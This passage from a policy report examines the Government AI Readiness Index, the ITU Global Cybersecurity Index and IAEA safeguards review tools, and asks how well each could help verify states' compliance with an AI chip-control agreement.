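f₂₅(x₂₅) − f₂₄(x₂₄) = [f₂₅(x₂₅) − f₂₅(x₂₄)] + [f₂₅(x₂₄) − f₂₄(x₂₄)]

The first bracket is the change in the country, measured by the new method throughout. The second is the effect of switching methods on unchanged data. To separate them, Oxford Insights would have to collect 2024 data for the new indicators and score every country again. Instead, it lists the old and new ranks side by side, including Spain's rise from 31st to 13th and Jamaica's from 122nd to 99th. It credits a newly published AI strategy with strengthening Jamaica's readiness. The strategy is a change in the country rather than in the method, but it is only a document.

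Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise in the ranking to a growing evidence base. They think its current position probably still understates its abilities, because there is little openness about government projects, access to data on where AI is in use is restricted, and the domestic technology sector runs largely apart from Western platforms. They say the gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests.

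The pillar scores are consistent with this. China ranks second in the world for Development and Diffusion and scores 91.14 for Governance, but only 49.02 for Public Sector Adoption, by far the lowest in the top ten. If it matched South Korea's 79.23 on that pillar, its total would rise from about 76.3 to 80.8, level with France in second place. Chinese government offices may actually use less AI than South Korean ones, but the score does not show whether researchers found little adoption or little information.

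That ambiguity matters in an agreement. Other members could offer training if the problem is capacity, but training would do nothing about secrecy, for which they would need access and independent sources. North Korea and Kiribati both score zero for Policy Capacity, but a low score means something different for a government that chooses to reveal little than for one that has nothing to reveal.

Ranks can move for odd reasons even when the method and data year stay the same, and the January correction is an accidental test of this. The December figures below come from Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, Shiraliyeva (2026), in *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking*, and the article on Egypt. The corrected totals for China, Egypt and the Philippines follow from their pillar scores.

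| Country | December version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| China | 75.55, 6th | 76.27, 8th |
| Philippines | 57.76, 49th | 60.51, 43rd |
| Egypt | 57.5, 51st | 59.10, 52nd |
| Türkiye | 58.10, 48th | 58.91, 53rd |

All four scores went up, but three of the four countries dropped in the ranking because others gained more. If an agreement had admitted the top 50, Türkiye would have qualified before the correction but not after it, even though its score rose. The gaps between adjacent ranks are often tiny. Greece, the Philippines and Iceland, in 42nd to 44th place, are within about 0.02 points of one another, and the six countries from 3rd to 8th are within 1.5 points.

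Oxford Insights deserves some credit for issuing the correction openly. It did the same two years earlier, when *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) noted minor corrections to a version released two weeks before. But the January 2026 text still says that the Philippines rose seven places, which matches its old rank of 49th, not its new one. A treaty body that tied duties to these numbers would need a more careful process, including a chance for states to challenge errors before they took effect.

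### Evidence from the governments themselves

The January report invites countries to submit evidence of their work for the 2026 edition. Oxford Insights explained the invitation in an article on 4 August 2026, arguing that an index measures only what is visible. China's case shows why this is a fair concern. Researchers working from public sources will miss programs that a government has not publicized, and may also miss those described only on an obscure website in a language they do not read.

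Submissions could correct some of these gaps, but somebody has to read the criteria, gather documents from several ministries, perhaps translate them, and meet a deadline. A large digital ministry can assign a team to this. In a small island state, one official may be responsible for broadband, cybersecurity and the national website, so the submission will probably wait. The 2026 edition could then show a wider gap between the two states' scores even if nothing had changed in either.

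A submission could raise a country's rank considerably. Suppose one persuaded the researchers to raise Egypt's Governance score by 20 points. Egypt's total would rise by 3 points, and if no other country's score changed, it would move from 52nd to 39th. Many governments publicize their rank, so some will think a submission is well worth a few weeks of paperwork.

Evidence from governments is also likely to be one-sided. A ministry will send its new inspection law but not the memo showing that it has hired no inspectors. The firm can check that the law exists much more easily than it can check whether anyone uses it. Submissions may therefore improve the index's coverage of documents but do little for its coverage of results. The firm could reduce the problem by publishing each submission, marking the scores it changed, and asking for proof that any new law is being used, such as a closed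 case.

The ability to assemble a file and send it on time is relevant to an AI agreement because declarations require much the same skill. A secretariat might reasonably treat a prompt and accurate submission as a small piece of evidence about a state's administration. It should not treat a missing submission as proof of incapacity, because taking part is voluntary and the government may have had other priorities.

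### Rating governments and advising them

Oxford Insights sells strategy advice, help building digital services, and evaluations. Its home page lists projects for Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government and several British public bodies, and one for Kenya's government and the United Nations Development Programme to build AI capacity in the Kenyan public sector. All three countries appear in the ranking. In the report, the firm's chief executive writes of supporting many governments as they work out what to do with AI.

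Consulting for governments could legitimately improve an index, because consultants who have worked in a ministry know which published strategies are serious. But a firm might hesitate to give a poor score to a client, or to a government it hopes to win as one. A client may also have a better idea than other governments of what evidence the researchers reward. Kenya's high Resilience score is not a sign of favoritism, since its membership of the safety network can explain it, and there is no evidence that clients in general receive higher scores than they should.

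The firm may have internal rules against such conflicts, but neither the report nor the home page describes a safeguard, such as a wall between consultants and scorers or a list of rated governments that are paying clients. The report names a six-member advisory council, but two of its members have close ties to programs in rated countries. One advises Bangladesh's AI program, and the other is a director at AI Singapore. They were presumably chosen for their expertise, but their ties mean the council is not a fully independent check.

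The overlap is growing. Oxford Insights' *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (October 2026) proposed a similar index for cities, based on a study of Abu Dhabi. Readers can make allowances for all this in a publication that governments read for ideas. An index that decided who received chips or joined a treaty would need stricter rules, and the simplest would be to bar the scorer from selling advice to the states it scores.

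### Where the index could help

The index's main advantage is its coverage. Few measures of AI governance include Nauru and Tuvalu alongside the United States, and an agreement that sought universal membership would need some information about all of them. The index also comes out every year, which is often enough for planning the next year's training budget, though far too rarely to show whether a chip register is current.

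The index is also fairly open. Oxford Insights offers the full dataset for download under a license that lets others adapt the work, and the report prints all six pillar scores for every country. Outsiders can therefore recover the weights or notice that Australia's total is wrong. *Are We Ready for AI?* found that AI readiness indices agree only weakly with one another, so it helps to see which components produced a given result.

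This openness would let a treaty secretariat ignore the totals and look up which countries have an AI law or a safety institute, then ask each institute what it has done. The secretariat could also use the AI Infrastructure scores, which are intended as a sign of readiness, as a first guess at which states would have the most to declare. The United States, China, France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have the five highest scores. The pillar combines computing capacity with data and supporting technology, so the secretariat would have to separate out the figures for chips before deciding where to send its first inspectors.

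## The ITU Global Cybersecurity Index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) rates states on cybersecurity, relying mainly on evidence from their own governments. It has published five editions of its Global Cybersecurity Index since 2015. The latest, from September 2024, covers 193 member states and the State of Palestine. The index measures commitments, meaning the laws, institutions and programs a government has set up to deal with attacks on computers and networks. As of December 2026, governments are answering the questionnaire for the sixth edition.

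### From one answer to a tier

Suppose that Southland, the invented state with the busy port, takes part in the index. Under the guidelines attached to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), its government names a focal point, an official who gathers information from other agencies and fills in an online questionnaire. One question is whether the country has a national computer incident response team, which coordinates the country's response to serious cyberattacks. Southland's focal point answers yes and links to the team's website.

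One supporting item is enough for full marks, and it can be a text, link, video or photo, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). ITU staff check that the evidence is relevant to the question and send the verified answer to the focal point, who has two weeks to approve it or contest it with new evidence. If the focal point does not respond, ITU uses the verified answer. ITU treats the documents as confidential, so no other state can see the evidence or dispute the answer.

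The answer is then scored 1 for yes, 0.5 for partial or in progress, and 0 for no. The fifth edition had 83 questions, one of them unscored, in five pillars worth up to 20 points each. The examples in the table come from ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024).

| Pillar | What ITU looks for | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Laws on cybercrime, data protection and the reporting of breaches | 151 countries had data protection rules in force |
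| Technical | Incident response teams, use of security standards | 139 had an active national response team |
| Organizational | A national strategy, a responsible agency, audits, child protection online | 132 had a national strategy |
| Capacity development | Awareness campaigns, training, education, research, support for industry | 123 trained cybersecurity professionals |
| Cooperation | Agreements with other states, with companies and between agencies | 166 had an international agreement |

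Each pillar score is a weighted average of the answers, multiplied by 20. If the response team question made up 10% of the technical pillar's weight, a yes would earn Southland 2 points and a partial answer 1 point.

The weights come from a group of 140 experts. Each expert receives a fixed number of points to divide among the items in the pillars they know about, and ITU averages the results. About 90% of the experts in the fifth edition worked for governments, so the officials of rated states largely decided how much each item should count. ITU did not show governments the weights while they were answering its questions, and averaging limits what any one country can gain. But averaging would do little to offset a preference that most officials share, such as a preference for items that a ministry can produce without help from companies or courts.

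The five pillar scores add up to a total out of 100, which determines the state's tier. The country counts come from ITU's *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024).

| Tier | Name | Score | Countries in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 to 100 | 46 |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to under 95 | 29 |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to under 85 | 49 |
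| 4 | Evolving | 20 to under 55 | 56 |
| 5 | Building | Under 20 | 14 |

A state can be in Tier 1, the "role-modelling" tier, and still have gaps. If all 82 scored questions counted equally, each would be worth about 1.2 points, and a state could answer no to four of them and stay in Tier 1. A state with full marks elsewhere could lose a quarter of its technical points and still score 95, enough for Tier 1. With no technical points, it would score 80, well inside Tier 3. ITU acknowledges that strong areas can make up for weak ones, but kept the simple average because it is easier to understand.

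Earlier editions ranked countries, until the member states instructed ITU to use tiers instead. ITU notes that differences between scores can be very narrow and within a range of error. Such a difference no longer affects countries in the same tier, but it can still separate two countries near a cutoff. ITU's experts also considered a quota that would have put the top 10% of countries in Tier 1, or about 19 countries instead of 46. Fixed cutoffs suit a treaty better, because under a quota, as in a ranking, a country's place depends on how other countries score. But the top tier is filling up, since the same cutoffs would have put only 30 countries there in the previous edition.

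### When a government does not reply

In the fifth edition, 172 countries named a focal point and 152 submitted a questionnaire. For the 42 that did not submit one, ITU staff researched the answers themselves and sent each government the draft to correct. If a government did not respond, the draft became the basis of its score. The sixth edition follows a similar procedure, with staff drawing on government websites and ITU databases.

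Data that ITU's staff collect without a country's help, like the data in the Government AI Readiness Index, will probably omit programs that the government has not publicized, and ITU warns that using such data may affect the country's position. The published list of tiers does not show which 42 countries did not submit data, so a treaty secretariat could not tell whether a state in a low tier lacked the institutions or just had not returned the form.

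Even cooperative governments overlook some of their own commitments. While checking answers, ITU found many countries that belonged to international agreements, or were joining them, without their focal points knowing. The checking evidently corrected some answers upward, but no question in the index covers whether the official who reports a country's commitments knows what they are. An AI agreement would need each national authority to make much more reliable declarations.

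### What a document can prove

The fifth edition involved reviewing over 30,000 links and more than 1,000 PDF files, according to the web page for ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index*. That is about 160 items per country, or two per scored question. A review on this scale can show that a law exists, that a government has published a strategy, or that a response team has a name, a website and a list of services. It should also catch a government that claims an institution it never set up, because an answer without evidence scores zero unless ITU's researchers find some.

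Much less of this evidence shows whether an institution works. A response team with two staff and one with two hundred could both submit a web page. A photo of a cyber drill shows that people took part, but not whether they restored the system. In the legal pillar, ITU says it does not assess how a country applies its laws, so a country earns points for a breach notification rule even if no company has obeyed it.

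It can also be hard to judge whether a measure exists. ITU reports that its reviewers struggled to decide whether a joint statement counts as an agreement, and whether a general law that never mentions computers applies to cyberattacks. They met regularly to keep their decisions consistent, but ITU accepts that some inconsistency probably remains in borderline cases.

ITU's FAQ lists the statement "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as incorrect. A high score means the country has more of the measures on ITU's list. Newmeyer (2015) made a similar criticism of the first edition, which ranked the United States first shortly before news of a huge data breach at the US Office of Personnel Management. The breach shows why readers should not treat the score as a measure of security, though one breach cannot refute an index of commitments.

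Some studies have still treated the index as a measure of how secure countries are. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) used it to pick the three best and three worst countries at cybersecurity on each continent. In *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, the World Bank economist Vergara Cobos (2024) used ITU data to plot countries' exposure to attack against their "protection". A treaty body could easily make the same mistake, especially if its members saw only the word "role-modelling" beside an applicant's name.

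The 2024 report also includes a few measurements of actual practice, which do not count toward the score. One is the share of providers that had adopted DNSSEC, a safeguard against forged answers when a computer looks up a web address. The share was 11.28% in Europe, where 20 countries reached Tier 1, and 13.13% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics where none did. These are regional figures for a single safeguard, so they are weak evidence about any one country. But a security company collected them by examining networks from outside, without asking governments for documents.

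### Comparisons with other measures

The closest alternative to the Global Cybersecurity Index is the National Cyber Security Index, run by the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian nonprofit. It covers 154 countries with the help of more than 100 data providers, according to Lani's *Building cyber resilience*. The academy updates the results continuously and requires public evidence for every positive answer, so outsiders can follow a link to the evidence and judge it themselves.

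Albania came first in the Estonian index in August 2026 with 98.33 points, as e-Governance Academy's *Albania* (2026) records, but it is in Tier 2 of ITU's index and ranks 62nd in a UN index of digital government. The two cybersecurity indices may differ only because their data come from different times. Albania's officials updated its entry in the Estonian index four times between March and August 2026, while its ITU tier rests on data from 2023 and 2024. Even close agreement would not prove much, since both indices give credit for policies and institutions. Euronews' *Which countries have the best cyber security?* (2026) put Albania at the top in its headline, which presents a measure of preparation as a measure of results.

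Assessors for the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, developed at Oxford, hold workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, and place a country at one of five stages on each topic. A workshop can bring out disagreement that a focal point's single answer to ITU would hide. However, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) argue in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* that this model and ITU's index share a weakness, because each rates institutions, but its users treat the rating as a sign of how well people are protected.

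The paper's main case is Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, and which ITU places in Tier 1. Drawing on earlier fieldwork in Jordanian homes, the paper describes how a domestic worker may not know that a camera is recording her, and may not know where to complain. It combines existing studies and collects no new data, so it cannot show how common this is. Members of an AI agreement would face a similar problem with whistleblowers, because a legal right to report hidden chips is of little use to a technician who doesn't know which office takes reports.

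In *Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) and the Role of its 5 Pillars* (2021), Bruggemann, Koppatz and colleagues examined how the eleven top countries rank on each pillar. If one country scores at least as high as another on all five pillars, their order holds whatever the weights, but if each leads on at least one, their order depends on the weights. Outsiders cannot extend this analysis to single questions, because ITU publishes pillar scores but not the underlying answers. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) preferred a rival dataset partly for that reason.

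The most ambitious test links the index to economic results. In *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024) examined whether industries that attackers often target grew faster between 2014 and 2021 in countries with high 2014 scores. They rated each industry's attractiveness to attackers by counting disclosed incidents in the United States, which ranged from 4 in agriculture, forestry and fishing to 237 in trade, restaurants and hotels. They left the United States out of the comparison. Heavily targeted industries grew faster where scores were higher, and the link was statistically significant.

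The design is clever because comparing industries within each country removes anything that helps or hurts the whole economy equally. But a country with early cybersecurity laws probably also had good internet access and reliable courts, and these may help retailers more than farmers. To deal with possible bias, Vergara Cobos and colleagues also used instrumental variables, a method that needs a variable that affects growth only through its link with the score. They built theirs by picking out countries where heavily targeted industries had grown more slowly. The variable therefore came from the same growth rates they were trying to explain, so this second result adds little independent support.

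Even if the link is causal, it concerns growth and not security. None of these comparisons shows that states with high scores detect intrusions sooner or recover from them faster.

### Why incident counts mislead

It seems natural to check the index by counting cyberattacks. If the scores meant anything, states with high scores would suffer fewer. The trouble is that the number of incidents on record depends on three things:

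Recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public

Good defenses should reduce the second factor, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose Northland faces 10,000 attempts a year, of which 1% succeed, and 80% of the successes become public, so it records 80 incidents. Southland faces 1,000 attempts, of which 4% succeed, and 30% of those become public, so it records 12. Northland looks almost seven times worse, though an attack on it is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

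Real data have the same problem. Rich countries have more worth stealing, and Vergara Cobos finds that high-income countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States have the highest exposure to attack. Developing countries have most of the world's people but account for only about 30% of publicly disclosed incidents. Over 40% of incidents worldwide probably go unreported.

The results also depend on the source of the incident data. Vergara Cobos and colleagues used two databases. High-income countries account for 76.2% of the roughly 11,000 incidents in the first, which draws heavily on English-language sources, and 69.5% of the 27,787 incidents in the second, which draws on news reports in 98 languages. The difference presumably reflects, at least in part, who writes about attacks. The researchers found a statistically significant link between incidents and lower GDP per person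 in the first database but not in the second.

Two studies of malware (harmful software) reached conflicting results. *Assessing the Macro-Level Correlates of Malware Infections Using a Routine Activities Framework* used an open repository of known infections and found more of them in countries with more technology and more political freedom. iTnews' *Poor countries suffer more from malware* reports on research that used a Microsoft tool, which scans computers about 600 million times a month, and found higher infection levels in poor countries. Infection levels also tended to differ in countries that had joined measures such as the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, a finding closer to what a test of ITU's index would need. Scans are a better basis for comparison than a list of known cases because they don't depend on a victim noticing the infection or a journalist reporting it, but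 they don't measure how much damage the infections caused.

A careful organization can also look bad because it detects more attacks. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed organizations and found that those in the United States reported more incidents over five years than those in Italy or the rest of Europe, but it notes that low numbers may mean attacks went unnoticed.

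The index adds to this problem by giving credit for laws that require companies to report breaches. If such a law works, more incidents become public and the count goes up. A state could therefore improve both its score and its security and still see more recorded attacks. High scores with few recorded incidents would be just as hard to interpret.

### How old a score is

ITU expects to collect answers for the sixth edition from August to December 2026, finish checking them by June 2027 and publish the report in late 2027. If the report comes out in November 2027, an answer submitted in August 2026 will be about 15 months old. The last two editions came out three years apart. If the seventh edition also comes out three years after the sixth, Southland's latest public score in late 2030 will still be based on an answer more than four years old.

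Members judging an applicant today would have to use the fifth edition, with data from 2023 and 2024. The e-Governance Academy complained of a similar delay in the 2017 edition, which relied on data from the first nine months of 2016. The delay matters more for a response team, which can lose its best people in a month, than for a law, which usually stays in force.

Editions are also hard to compare, as are those of the Government AI Readiness Index. The average score rose by 27% between the last two editions, but ITU had changed the questions and weights.

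### Overlap with an AI agreement

Of the eight duties that verification would place on a member state, the protection of confidential data is the one the index comes closest to measuring. An inspection would produce records that companies and rival governments would like to steal, such as the layout of a data center or notes on a company's training code. ITU assesses whether a state applies recognized security standards, audits its systems and has a response team, all of which would help the state keep such records safe and react if they leak. A secretariat could use the technical pillar to identify applicants with no response team and offer them help before any inspection data exist.

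The index is a weaker guide to whether a state could stop a determined thief. The most capable attackers would probably be foreign intelligence services, and a team that copes well with criminals may not notice them. The host state might also be the one spying, for example by breaking into the inspectors' laptops, and a high score is no evidence against that.

A few other items partly overlap with the duties of an AI agreement. The breach notification rules and audit requirements in the legal pillar show that a government has at least tried to make companies report information they might prefer to withhold. The cooperation pillar covers legal assistance agreements, which could help investigators follow a case across borders. It also covers work between agencies, which 122 countries reported. A national authority would need such cooperation to merge customs records with company reports.

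None of the 20 indicators in the reference model for ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* covers the remaining duties, such as counting chips, controlling their export, or getting foreign inspectors through customs and into a server hall. The index also awards points for child protection strategies and school curricula, which is reasonable for measuring national cybersecurity but irrelevant to an AI agreement.

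The evidence behind the scores would be more useful to a treaty secretariat than the scores themselves. It includes the text of each law and proof that each team exists, already sorted by question. ITU cannot share this evidence with third parties, but an applicant could send the same file to the secretariat. The secretariat could then call the response team's emergency number at night to check whether anyone answers.

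## The IAEA's self-assessment and review tools

The IAEA reviews how well states keep track of their nuclear material, but it publishes no score or ranking. It uses safeguards to check that the material stays in peaceful use. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, must set up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2021) explain in *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* that the state creates a national authority, gives it legal powers and staff, and establishes procedures for measuring and recording the material. The authority collects records from plant operators, reports to the IAEA and deals with its inspectors.

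### Tools for safeguards, safety and security

Since 2004, the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) has sent peer review missions to states that ask for them. In 2021, the IAEA added a self-assessment that the state completes before the team arrives. The first mission to use it went to Bangladesh in 2022, according to Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*.

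COMPASS is an assistance program that the IAEA launched in 2020. The IAEA and national officials first carry out a joint assessment of six areas, from the legal framework to staff training. They then agree on a work plan to fill the gaps they found. The plan can include legal advice, courses, software and equipment. Since 2024, an ISSAS mission has served as the joint assessment.

Despite its similar name, eSARIS covers safety, not safeguards. It is the IAEA's online tool for the Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety, and states use it to review how they regulate the risk of accidents and radiation exposure. The matching peer reviews are Integrated Regulatory Review Service missions, which compare a state's regulation of nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety with IAEA standards, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* explains.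 A separate tool covers nuclear security, or protection against theft and sabotage. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Criteria-Based Self-Assessment Tool for the Implementation of the CPPNM and its Amendment* is a free web tool that states can use to assess how fully they have implemented the main treaty on nuclear security.

A nuclear regulator could be excellent at preventing reactor accidents and still keep poor records of the country's plutonium. Members of an AI agreement would need to make a similar distinction, because an institute that tests AI models for dangerous behavior may not know how many chips the country holds.

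### From request to follow-up

The IAEA's (2021) guidelines for ISSAS set out a long timetable. The IAEA encourages a state that wants a mission in January 2028 to apply in January 2027. Between April and July 2027, the team leader and a coordinator spend two or three days in the state to agree on the scope of the review and the sites to visit.

The state then assesses itself. For each area under review, it describes in three or four pages how it meets the IAEA's conditions. It also lists the gaps it has found and what it is doing about them, including any money or staff it has committed. It sends the results to the IAEA by November, along with its laws, procedures and organization charts.

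The mission lasts three to seven working days. The team usually has four to seven members, a mix of IAEA staff and outside experts, and the host state agrees to the final list. One member is normally a safeguards inspector from a section that does not inspect the host. The team reads documents, interviews officials and watches people work. The guidelines describe an interview as an exchange of views, not an interrogation. The report does not attribute opinions to individuals.

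At the end, the team presents its findings, which can include recommendations, suggestions and good practices. A recommendation must rest on one of the main reference documents, such as the state's own safeguards agreement, while a suggestion can rest on the team's experience. A good practice is one that other states might copy. The state receives a draft report about a month later and has another month to correct factual errors, but it cannot change the recommendations. The final report is due in April 2028, with an action plan that includes deadlines. The IAEA advises reviewing progress every year. If the state asks for a follow-up mission, it usually takes place two to four years after the first.

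The process takes about 15 months from request to report, or about nine with the minimum six months of preparation. The draft AI treaty discussed earlier gives members 120 days to register their chips, so a similar review would have to start well before the treaty took effect to reveal problems in time.

### What the reviewers ask

The questions cover the same six areas as the COMPASS assessment. The second column of the table paraphrases one question from each area, and the third adapts it to an AI agreement.

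| Area | Question in the ISSAS guidelines | Possible question for an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Can the authority enter any nuclear facility at any time to inspect it? | Can the authority enter a private data center without the owner's consent? |
| Accounting and reporting | What must happen when too much material is unaccounted for? | What must happen when a chip count falls short of the register? |
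| Export and import controls | What arrangements link the export control body with the safeguards authority? | How does the register office find out that customs has cleared a shipment of chips? |
| Information system | Does the authority have a record of all nuclear material, its location and who is responsible for it? | Does the authority have the same information for all AI chips above the limit? |
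| Inspections | Which penalties can the authority use against an operator that breaks the rules? | Which penalties could it use against a large cloud company? |
| Resources and training | How does the state get equipment through customs quickly? | Could an inspection team's instruments reach a server hall within 24 hours? |

The IAEA's questions follow from duties that the state has already accepted. The team and the state adjust the scope to the nuclear material and facilities that exist, so a state with no reactors is not faulted for lacking reactor inspectors. The same approach would suit an AI agreement that included both Northland, with its four large data centers, and Southland, with none. The review also doesn't combine the answers into a total, so a good information system can't make up for a law that gives inspectors no right of entry.

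Some of the questions would be hard to answer with a document alone, such as whether the authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. A government with an impressive nuclear law could still have to admit that its safeguards office has stayed at three employees for ten years.

But in accounting and reporting, where actual performance matters most, the guidelines rely heavily on documents. They divide this area into twelve topics, and for all twelve the only evidence they list is the relevant laws, regulations or regulatory guides. Most questions are about whether the authority has set a requirement, which law obliges it to do so, and which document contains the details. One of the few exceptions, a question on measuring gains and losses of material, is about whether operators customarily follow the rules.

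The guidelines warn reviewers against using the questions as a simple yes/no checklist and set aside a substantial part of the mission for observing practices. The visit is much of what distinguishes ISSAS from a readiness index. If a treaty body borrowed only the questionnaire, a state could answer most of the accounting section by citing its laws, much as it can for the ITU index.

The visit also has limits. The state helps choose which organizations and facilities the team sees, and under the guidelines a mission is not a safeguards inspection. The team can discover that a plant's staff do not understand their own reporting procedure, but it is not tasked with finding plants the government has never mentioned.

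### Why a government might admit its weaknesses

The IAEA initially gives the report only to the authorities concerned, its contributors and relevant IAEA staff. The host state decides whether anyone else sees it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results, but a government can admit to a problem without attracting press coverage or falling in a ranking.

An underfunded authority may want a critical report. *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a page hosted by Indonesia's nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, describes the report as "an Agency-blessed reference as leverage" with national decision-makers. A safeguards office that every year asks the finance ministry for two more inspectors can show it a recommendation from the IAEA. This gives the office a reason to be candid about staffing, but perhaps also to exaggerate how many people it needs.

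States have some incentive to overstate how well their systems work. The IAEA considers the quality of a state's system when it plans inspections, so a state that wants fewer inspections benefits from looking competent. Using the review as an entry test for an AI agreement would strengthen that incentive, so members would need other evidence to decide who could join.

### A tool for regulators and plant operators

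Many reporting errors begin at a nuclear plant, before the national authority sees the figures. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with the consulting firm Environmental Resources Management and an American nuclear facility on a self-assessment tool for both regulators and operators. *Developing an SSAC Self-Assessment Tool for Operators and Regulators* (Frazar and Hamilton, 2017) notes that a simple clerical error or a slow reply from an authority can lead IAEA inspectors to ask more questions or schedule extra inspections. Frazar and Hamilton designed the tool to help organizations find the causes of their inefficiency and aligned it with the IAEA's own self-assessment tools.

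The project produced a prototype, which an operating facility tested in 2017, according to a presentation of the same name by Frazar, Innes-Jones and Hamilton. Feedback from one facility can show whether staff understand the questions and find them useful. It would take a larger test to show whether facilities that rate themselves poorly later make more reporting errors.

The idea would transfer fairly easily to AI. A data center operator might discover problems that a government questionnaire about national laws would never reveal. For example, its purchasing department might record chips by order number while its engineers record them by server, so that nobody can reconcile the two lists.

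### How a state's capability affects inspections

Even when a state's SSAC is good, IAEA inspectors verify its accounts by checking items at random. Suppose a store contains 1,000 containers of nuclear material and 50 of them are empty. If inspectors check 45 at random, the chance that they find at least one empty container is about 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The state's rating of its own records does not affect this calculation.

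The state's capability affects how much work the inspectors have to do. Cooley and Moran, who work at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons complex, discuss six "state-specific factors" that the IAEA considers when it plans its work in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. One is the technical capability of the SSAC. The others are the type of safeguards agreement together with the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state, its nuclear industry, which inspection methods are practical there, its cooperation, and the IAEA's past experience in the country.

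According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts begin the planning by identifying routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, including by building a secret plant, and estimating how long each would take. Quicker routes and those that involve more sensitive material require more checking. The analysts set detection targets for the steps on each route, then choose inspections and other measures that can meet the targets.

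In Cooley and Moran's account, the quality of the SSAC matters at the last stage, where it can change how many checks the IAEA needs to meet its targets, but not the targets themselves or the possible routes. If the national authority verifies a plant's figures before submitting them, or shares its equipment with the IAEA, inspectors can save time. If the authority cannot ensure that its reports are accurate, inspectors may have to examine more records, take more measurements and stay longer. A low assessment therefore leads to more checking and offers of training, whereas a public ranking would just place the state lower on the list.

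The IAEA can rely only partly on even a very capable authority. Cooley and Moran point out that the authority is usually part of the government, so inspectors must assume it would be complicit if the state diverted material. When they wrote, the IAEA had not worked out how to use the authority's own inspection records to save effort without weakening its own checks. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with a national chip register, however well the authority maintained it.

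Cooley and Moran also considered combining their cooperation ratings into one score for each state but rejected the idea. Some parts of cooperation matter more than others, and the right weights depend on the state's nuclear industry. They expected the choice of weights to be controversial and the resulting ranking even more so. More importantly, the IAEA could not use a total to work out how to change its inspections or help the state improve.

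They suggest grading each area separately instead, with a different response for each grade. For the highest grade, the IAEA recommends the state's practice to others. For the second it takes no action, for the third it consults the state about improvements, and for the lowest it provides assistance. A treaty secretariat could use this system for each of the eight duties in an AI agreement. Officials would then know how to respond to a state that declares its chips accurately but is slow to admit inspectors.

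The same approach makes it easier to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of will. The draft AI treaty would combine the two in a single judgment of risk. Cooley and Moran write that poor cooperation can result from an authority's lack of powers, money or understanding, or from unwillingness. The IAEA mainly responds by working with the state, but if the state refuses to improve, the Director General can report it to the Board of Governors, where member states decide what to do.

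The IAEA's results for 2025 show why the reason matters, because training accountants in Iran or Ukraine would not have solved the problems the agency faced there. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the agency could not reach a conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, and the EU blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. The agency also could not give Ukraine its highest level of assurance, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, because wartime conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some material.

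### Evidence that the reviews work

The IAEA carried out 24 ISSAS missions in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021. It has since sent at least four more, to Bangladesh, Cameroon, Ghana and Bolivia. These missions reached at most 27 countries, while 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Reviews are voluntary, so the states that most need one may never ask for it.

COMPASS has also worked with few states, though more intensively. Its pilot phase ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA carried out 96 activities, almost 14 per country on average. In the IAEA's *COMPASS*, an official from Malaysia's Department of Atomic Energy calls the program "a game changer" that helped identify gaps. She says it helped Malaysia review its safeguards regulations, develop technical guidelines and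 license conditions, and improve training within the authority in two years.

The changes are specific, and the official was well placed to know about them. But she worked for the department that received the help, and the IAEA published her remarks. She also describes better rules and training, not fewer reporting errors or faster access for inspectors.

The evidence from Tajikistan is similar. In *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, an article by Mutluer in the IAEA's own magazine, the director of Tajikistan's nuclear safety agency says that an ISSAS mission helped his staff understand the requirements and how to streamline verification. Tajikistan has since held training courses for its neighbors, which suggests its officials gained some confidence in the subject but does not measure how well they do their own accounting.

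Bangladesh has done more practical work. After its 2022 mission, it joined the first regular COMPASS cycle, which followed the pilot phase and began in 2024. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* lists a joint review of its safeguards regulations, training in nuclear material accounting for its regulator, and a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant. A mock inspection can reveal problems that a review of regulations would miss, such as a missing key or an out-of-date inventory. The brief lists the exercise as completed but gives no results.

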